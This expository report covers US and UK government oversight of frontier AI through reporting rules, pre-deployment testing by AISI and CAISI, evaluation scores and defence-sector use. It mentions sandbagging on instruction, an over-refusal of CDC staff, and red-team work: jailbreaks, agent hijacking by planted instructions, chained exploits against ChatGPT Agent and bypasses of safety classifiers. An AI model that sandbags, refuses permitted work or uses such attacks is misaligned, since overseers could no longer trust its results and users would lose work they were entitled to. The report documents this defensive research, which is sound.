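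In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Each company would email the bureau about any training run above the threshold that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule would have given officials notice of a model before it existed, which no voluntary commitment did.

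The routine was slower to pass on unexpected findings. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, notifies BIS on 15 April, receives questions that day and answers them by 15 May. On 16 May its engineer discovers that the model can take over pump controllers. The next notification is due on 15 July, and answers to any questions sent that day are due on 14 August, 90 days after the discovery. Alder could volunteer the finding sooner, but the proposed rule had no emergency deadline.

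A finding like hers might also have fallen outside the test results that companies had to hand over. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government never required companies to run particular evaluations or to report when particular abilities emerged. A developer that ran few tests therefore had few results to report. The proposed rule partly closed this gap by letting BIS ask for other information on a model's safety or on risks to national security.

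BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that the computing threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The reporting requirement was meant for the next generation of models, and companies that planned to train one had to report. But a dangerous ability in a model just below the threshold could have gone unreported.

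BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids disclosing them unless withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the government learned. The proposed rule did not mention the testing center, although the center, like BIS, belonged to the Commerce Department and employed its specialists in evaluating models.

### Two institutes and two agreements

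Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week, around the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government had set up earlier that year. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US testing center, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI).

At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain was quicker to act on this. UK AISI reported in 2024 that it had already tested one unnamed frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on them.

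US AISI had no legal power to demand a model, so it needed the companies' consent. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes had agreed in April to develop tests jointly.

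The agreements and the reporting duty complemented each other. The order let the government compel a developer to hand over its own test results, but BIS did not test the model. Government staff did run tests under the agreements, but only on two companies' models and only while those companies cooperated.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Testing a model for dangerous skills takes knowledge that NIST mostly lacks. The Energy Department and its laboratories have the expertise on nuclear weapons, and the NSA and CISA have the knowledge of hostile hackers. Order 14110 had divided the work among departments in a similar way, so each could have ended up with part of the information about what a model could do. Commerce collected the companies' reports, Energy had 270 days to develop tools for testing nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure risks, and Homeland Security had 180 days to assess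 how AI might help someone make such weapons.

On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), chaired by US AISI. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's chief AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and equipment, develop new evaluations, and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming in fields from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities.

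This addressed fragmentation at the stage of understanding, because specialists could interpret a result before anyone wrote it up. Evidence of such cooperation came a month later. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA helped US AISI with its hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how hard and how realistic the tasks were. This evidence does not show that the agencies passed the results up to decision-makers.

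### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before launch and published them about four weeks after the Claude release and two weeks after the o1 release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the joint testing. Both of NIST's public summaries describe the length of access only as "a limited period", so readers cannot tell whether the testers had as long as the one to two weeks that UK AISI has estimated for its lightest round of tests.

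The institutes ran separate tests of cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. For Sonnet, they also tested the safeguards. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of tools, then proposed a command. The evaluators' software ran the command on an isolated computer and returned the output, and the model proposed the next step. In the American hacking test, an attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or used 100 messages.

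The table gives the main scores and, for comparison, the best result among the older models the testers also ran. In December, those models included the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
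| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The third row gives the model's improvement as a share of the largest improvement humans had achieved. The other rows give the share of tasks solved. On UK AISI's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

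The testers concluded that o1 was about as capable as the older models, except in cryptography challenges. It solved every American hacking challenge that any other model solved, plus three that none of the others did. The testers gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved one of the three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one. If its true success rate on that last task was 10%, testers who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of missing the ability.

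o1 also went on solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress. A longer allowance might therefore have raised its score.

Small differences between the scores mean little. On the 40 hacking challenges, o1's 45% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which measures how far the score might shift with a different sample of tasks. UK AISI had only 13 apprentice-level tasks, so Sonnet's rise at that level from 36% in November to 46% in December amounts to little more than one task. In the machine-learning test, Sonnet scored 57% in November, but no comparison model got above 49% in December. Chance or changes in the testers' setup could explain both shifts.

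The o1 report also contains an error that could have misled officials who read only its opening summary of the British results. That summary puts o1 at 46% on apprentice-level tasks, equal to Sonnet, while the detailed section and NIST's summary put it at 36%, ten points behind.

In biology, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, however, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 also improved with such tools. Testing without tools would therefore have missed an ability that officials would have wanted to know about. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, so some evidence stayed inside the governments.

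NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases, as earlier research had found with other models.

### What the testers warned about

Some of the limits came from the model versions the institutes received. The early o1 had faults in using tools and formatting its answers. The testers added workarounds, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests. This makes o1's low software score hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill or only failed to use the tools correctly. The testers had also tuned their agents on Sonnet, which could favour Sonnet over the models they compared it with.

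Time and money also limited the tests. The testers spent far less on each task than a human would have cost and tried few ways of building an agent around the model. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that UK AISI did not have time to assess the "ceiling of capabilities" for o1. The institutes expected that users with months to experiment would find techniques the testers had missed.

The tests also left large gaps. Most of the British hacking tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, only two required expert skill, and none matched what a state's hackers can do. UK AISI did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also did not test knowledge of critical infrastructure, so it would not have noticed if o1 had been unusually good at attacking water plants.

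Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that the results should not be taken to mean a model was safe or fit for release. The institutes measured some abilities, but no official had to approve the launch or object to it. As far as the published record shows, the institutes gave their findings to the developer, which then decided whether to release the model. Neither test found an ability alarming enough to show how officials would have responded.

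All these scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks o1 first of 86 models at its release and 124th of 248 in a later count. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% when that report was written.

### January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Order 14110, ending developers' duty to report about a year after the first survey. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule, and the rescission removed the instruction it was based on. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could order similar reports.

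Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments of 2023, and US AISI kept its voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it renegotiated after it was renamed. California and New York later passed reporting laws. But federal officials no longer had a right to see developers' test results or to be told about large training runs before they began.

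## Testing agreements under the second Trump administration, 2025 to May 2026

After the reporting duty ended, the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024 were the government's main formal route to unreleased models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the institute that ran them was expected to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that earlier officials had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations".

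CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept its agreements and continued testing. The TRAINS Taskforce expanded and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The 2024 agreements covered research on "safety risks", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Lutnick's list mentions safety only in the institute's old name and directs CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". Its examples do not include the risk that a model might evade human control, which UK AISI still tests for, but the list does not forbid CAISI's staff from studying it.

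Lutnick also gave CAISI the new duties of assessing foreign models, including any hidden backdoors, measuring how the United States stood against its competitors, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The same office therefore tests American developers' models and defends their interests abroad. No public evidence suggests that this has changed a test result, but it gives CAISI another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose consent it already needs.

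The item on the list useful for sharing evidence was an instruction for CAISI to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. CAISI was also to keep cooperating with BIS, the Commerce bureau that had collected the compulsory reports under President Biden.

### The terms of the agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A day earlier, journalists had reported that the administration was considering closer oversight of new models. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already alarmed officials. CAISI also had a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, had reportedly been forced out after four days.

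NIST said the parties had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that they now rested on "updated MOUs". Parties often choose an MOU, or memorandum of understanding, when they do not want to be legally bound. Officials have not explained which terms changed. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published any of the five agreements, so outsiders know about the terms only from press releases and company blogs.

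As in 2024, the agreements' central term is access to models before and after public release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is up from 2024, when the institute published results for two models. Testing after release is also useful because developers keep changing their products and attackers keep finding new methods.

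CAISI often receives versions of models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Classified tests matter when evaluators can only check an answer against secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct, for example, an evaluator needs the correct answer, which the developer's staff are usually not allowed to see. The developer may then learn less about the result than the government does.

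Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. The companies receive the findings and decide what to do about them, since NIST describes the resulting product changes as voluntary. Microsoft's agreement includes joint development of test datasets and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Microsoft signed with UK AISI at the same time, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the work with both institutes as covering safeguards as well as models.

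None of the announcements mentions a duty to submit a model. A British case from later in 2026 shows that testing can depend on a company's choice. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. UK AISI had tested the previous version, although Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations. Neither side said that the relationship had ended, and Anthropic's reason is not public. The American agreements may be stricter than the British arrangement, but they also began as voluntary.

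The announcements also do not give officials a right to see models that a company uses only internally, or to be told that such models exist. Some developers have lent CAISI unreleased models, so officials can get such information through this channel.

Sharing findings with other agencies also seems to be optional. NIST says evaluators from across government "may participate". If an NSA specialist takes part in a test, the NSA learns something without needing a report, but no published term requires CAISI to tell CISA what it found if nobody from CISA attends. The unpublished texts might contain such a requirement, and officials can share findings voluntarily.

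### The flaws that CAISI and UK AISI found

The companies have published the fullest accounts of work under the agreements. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two institutes had attacked their safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand the design, and it kept attacking the product after release. The team found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws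 with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, CAISI would have recorded two flaws as harmless. The team needed experts in both conventional computer security and AI, as well as time after the launch.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the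 product, correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real user's account.

The institutes also tested the filters Anthropic uses to detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, including the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several successful attacks. One exposed a weakness so general that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic gave the testers the filters' live scores and talked to them daily during critical periods.

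This access was much deeper than the short, black-box tests that outside evaluators usually get. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But the companies chose which findings to publish, and published ones they had already acted on. CAISI's own announcement two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), referred readers to the companies' posts for the details.

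In these cases, information went mostly from the government to the developer. The testers found the flaws and the company could fix them, so a finding could lead to a decision within a day. This is good evidence that the arrangement works for flaws in a product, but little evidence of how well it works for findings that only officials can act on, such as a new hacking ability that requires power companies to update their systems.

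### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's published evaluations are of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs it to publish them, and it doesn't need the developers' permission because they release the models' weights for anyone to download. The table lists five of these evaluations.

| Model | CAISI's report | Tests of ability | Result against American models |
|---|---|---|---|
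| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 13 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 | Below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 | Level with a model about 8 months old |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 | Level with a model about 6 months old, or about 4 on hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | 2, both on hacking | 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack, against 28.5 |

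The September 2025 evaluation also covered security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking by planting malicious instructions in material that a model was reading while it worked. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick called the report proof that "American AI dominates". The results support an American lead, though Lutnick was not a neutral judge of them.

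Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement. CAISI found that it solved 40% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, the same share as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows most clearly why a government might want its own tests. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI fixed its set of nine tests before seeing the results. Two of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained the model on their questions. On three public mathematics tests, V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to the best American model. On a private software test it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

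To turn nine scores into one estimate of the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and it assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. CAISI then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving any given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point lead that multiplies the odds by 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

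The single figure depends on CAISI's choice to give equal weight to hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An official worried about attacks on water plants would weight them differently. The July report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, measured hacking separately and found a shorter lag there. UK AISI measured the same model at four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier models with downloadable weights. The agreement between the institutes is reassuring, although they work closely together and may miss some of the same things.

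These lags give officials a rough deadline. If a test finds a dangerous skill in an unreleased American model, a model with similar skill may be free to download within about half a year of the American release. Safeguards on a downloadable model offer little protection because anyone running the weights can remove them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to write working attacks.

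CAISI and UK AISI had still less time with Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes warned that their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it rested on one test.

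CAISI's reports on Chinese models are also a main source of its public scores for American models, which they include for comparison. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) lists browser test scores of 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The public has seen few of the center's 40-odd evaluations in any form, and its publications stopped later in 2026.

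### Britain's measurements of the trend

UK AISI has published more about how fast AI capabilities are changing than about how individual models rank. Its first trends report drew on tests of more than 30 systems, and its staff normally ran each task ten times per model. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they finished them more than 40% of the time. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks meant for someone with over ten years' experience.

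On UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with relevant doctorates scored 38%, and models passed that score in early 2024. In another study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible plan than those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI also checked some of the models' instructions in a laboratory, which provides stronger evidence than a written test alone.

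Safeguards improved unevenly. For certain categories of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. UK AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The clearest trend is in hacking. UK AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take an expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the length would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

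Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon exceeded both forecasts by a wide margin, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. The institute could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set had become too easy to measure the newest models. UK AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other completion times were experts' estimates. Leaving out any one earlier model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on any single model's score.

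### Why the tests probably understate ability

Both institutes limited the number of tokens, or short pieces of words, that a model could process while working on a task. UK AISI set the limit at 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and reports that scores would probably keep rising beyond that. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under the lower limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Newer models gain most from a larger allowance, so a fixed limit hides more of what they can do, and these are the models officials most need to understand. A patient attacker could use as many tokens as they could pay for.

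The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, also changes the score. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public set of software problems by almost 40% over a basic one. The gap has narrowed since then, perhaps because the test has become too easy. The prompt also matters. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 its mathematics problems without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, scores fell by 5 to 10%. The model scored 21% on the browser test in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. That difference is bigger than CAISI's stated margin of error would normally allow, and a change in the set-up may explain it.

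Test results also depend on which safeguards are active and which version of a model testers can access. For the July 2026 comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, switched off. The refusals that developers had trained into the models remained, and could have lowered some scores. A later build of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, so a test of an early build can be out of date by launch.

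Recognising a test lowers a model's score only if the model also sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, in which case more time and better tools may not help. UK AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers instructed them to, but it had no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 had done so spontaneously. Spontaneous sandbagging was then a possibility with some experimental support, while the effects of token limits and scaffolds were already measurable.

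Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-guarded company. DeepSeek's model looked about six months more advanced on the tests DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's.

### What companies promise to tell governments

Officials run their own tests but still depend on developers to report what company staff discover. Many companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling severe risks. In December 2025, SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%. One criterion was how firmly a company promises to share information with governments and other companies.

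| Company | Score for sharing | What the framework promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To notify a US government body if a model needs more than its basic level of protection |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | To give the Emirati government more detail than it gives other companies |
| Amazon | 75% | To share threats with government agencies and other developers |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | To aim to inform "appropriate government authorities" in defined cases |
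| OpenAI | 10% | To work with governments, without saying what it will share |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less. Google DeepMind's promise applies only if the company judges that a model has reached one of its critical thresholds and poses a material risk to overall public safety. OpenAI does not commit to alerting anyone outside the company if a model reaches its highest level of danger.

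Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In August it changed this to "we may notify", and said it "may" give government agencies fuller versions of its publications. It did not publish a reason for the change.

Companies may do more or less than their written promises suggest. OpenAI scored 10% the same year it gave UK AISI its internal policies and unguarded models, and xAI signed with CAISI nine months after softening its wording. Anthropic scored 90% and later withheld a model from UK AISI, which its promise to an American body did not forbid. A firm commitment is still useful because officials can point to it when a company would prefer to stay silent. But none of the 12 companies promises to let outside evaluators write reports without interference.

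The frameworks also do little to commit companies to look for kinds of risk they have not already listed, which would matter to Alder, the invented developer. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for such commitments, and the other three scored at most 10%. Promises to notify a government mostly depend on a model crossing a threshold for a listed danger. Even if Alder made a promise as firm as Anthropic's, it would not have to report the engineer's overnight result until somebody at the company decided that taking over a pump controller crossed its hacking threshold.

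## What defence and intelligence customers learn, July 2025 to March 2026

Officials whose staff use a company's models every day do not have to wait for the company to report a finding. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*, the Pentagon initially set aside $1.9 million for OpenAI, about 1% of the maximum.

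The companies were to build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon wanted more experience with frontier models and wanted the companies to understand military needs. It did not mention looking for dangerous abilities in its announcement, but some of the companies' terms could still have given officials information about them. Anthropic agreed to exchange performance data and operational feedback with the department, and to help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. OpenAI offered its government customers "insight into what's coming next", so a buyer might hear about a future model before CAISI received a copy to test.

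### Models and engineers inside classified networks

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes versions of Claude built using feedback from national security agencies. They refuse fewer requests involving classified material and are better at certain languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. Published test scores for Claude therefore come from a model closely related to the one intelligence analysts use, and outside researchers cannot measure the difference.

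The Pentagon runs its own tests before it approves a new Claude model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The tests suit a buyer who wants to know whether the model can do a particular job, and the department does not publish the results.

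Companies also place engineers with government users. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) provides for security-cleared OpenAI engineers to help the department, with cleared safety researchers also involved. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic later sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA, which was already using the company's Claude Mythos model.

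An engineer on site can pass on practical knowledge that rarely gets into a report. If the engineer from Alder, the invented developer, worked beside a military hacking team, she could tell them about the debugging tool and the overnight run. She could tell her own company little, because colleagues without clearances may not hear about a classified failure even if they could fix it. Because she works for the seller, she also has a reason to show the model at its best.

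### What users find out, and what they never ask

Customers see rare failures that tests are too small to catch. Suppose a model invents a source in one report out of 10,000. An evaluator who runs 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of seeing it. An office that requests 20,000 reports a day would get about two invented sources a day, though someone would have to notice and flag them. The Pentagon's scale could help reveal such failures. By February 2026 its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, served 3 million civilian and military staff, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

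Users also learn how a model behaves with its safeguards on. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. Evaluators testing a version without safeguards would probably have missed the problem.

Ordinary use produces no evidence about abilities the customer doesn't need. If the Pentagon bought Alder's model to translate intercepted messages, its linguists might know within weeks which dialects it handled badly, but they would never connect it to a pump controller. They would also have no reason to run this year's model and last year's on the same fixed set of tasks, so they could mistake a sharp rise in ability for good service.

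Military and intelligence hackers are an important exception, because they would use a model for hacking, the skill that worries other officials. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, so Pentagon users may have learned a good deal about Claude's hacking ability. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published what those users found.

### Why the knowledge stays with the user

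A single prompt can reveal a target, a source or a plan, so the record of a model's failure often has to be as secret as the mission. Civilian agency staff need both a clearance and an official reason to read that record. CAISI works mainly on unclassified evaluations.

Contract terms and technical arrangements add to the difficulty. Anthropic cannot read the prompts that Pentagon staff send to Claude Gov or see the risk score that a monitoring tool gives each prompt, so it could not pass the scores on to CAISI. The Pentagon could, but no published term of these agreements requires it to. OpenAI released only selected clauses of its agreement, and had to negotiate a new one before it could serve the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies.

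Studies of surprise attacks describe similar habits. Before Pearl Harbor, the Army and Navy each kept evidence that the other could have used. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar held a US visa, but it did not alert the FBI, which could have searched for him. In each case, officers judged evidence by its value to their own mission. An analyst who finds that a model writes excellent attack code may likewise see a useful tool and have no reason to think of the water plants that CISA helps protect.

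This is an inference from how the agencies work. In 2001 a CIA analyst refused to answer an FBI agent. Nobody has documented a similar refusal to share knowledge of an AI model, though secrecy would make one hard to document. The Pentagon and the NSA also belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, so their specialists can use their experience when they help CAISI with a test.

### Warnings about Grok that did reach the Pentagon

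In the best-documented case from these months, agencies did share what they knew. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a classified NSA review of several language models in November 2024 found security problems in xAI's Grok that it did not find in others, including Claude. People familiar with the review told the newspaper that the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

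Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI had done too little to test the system for weaknesses by attacking it. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, sent the GSA's senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures. The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, sent critical memos up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

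The Pentagon gave xAI one of the four awards in July 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to let it into classified systems. The agencies had apparently discovered the problems, understood them and told people in the department. This looks like the pattern Richard Betts described in 1978, in which leaders hear a warning and go ahead. Most of the evidence for it here, however, comes from unnamed people. The decision may also have been defensible. xAI had released newer versions of Grok since the NSA's review, officials found the model useful for imitating an enemy in war games, and a GSA official said his agency had followed its procedures.

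Congress knew less. On 15 March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the committee that oversees the Pentagon, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request a copy of the xAI agreement and a summary of the NSA and GSA findings. Warren (2026) also asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual testing. Her account of the classified review came from the Wall Street Journal, and she might not have known about the review without that report.

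### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, but its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

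The Pentagon argued that commanders answer to an elected president and must already obey the law, so a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the broader argument that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

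Drawing on what his company knew about its models, Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He added that Claude might collect more about Americans than intended if officials used it to monitor them, and that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

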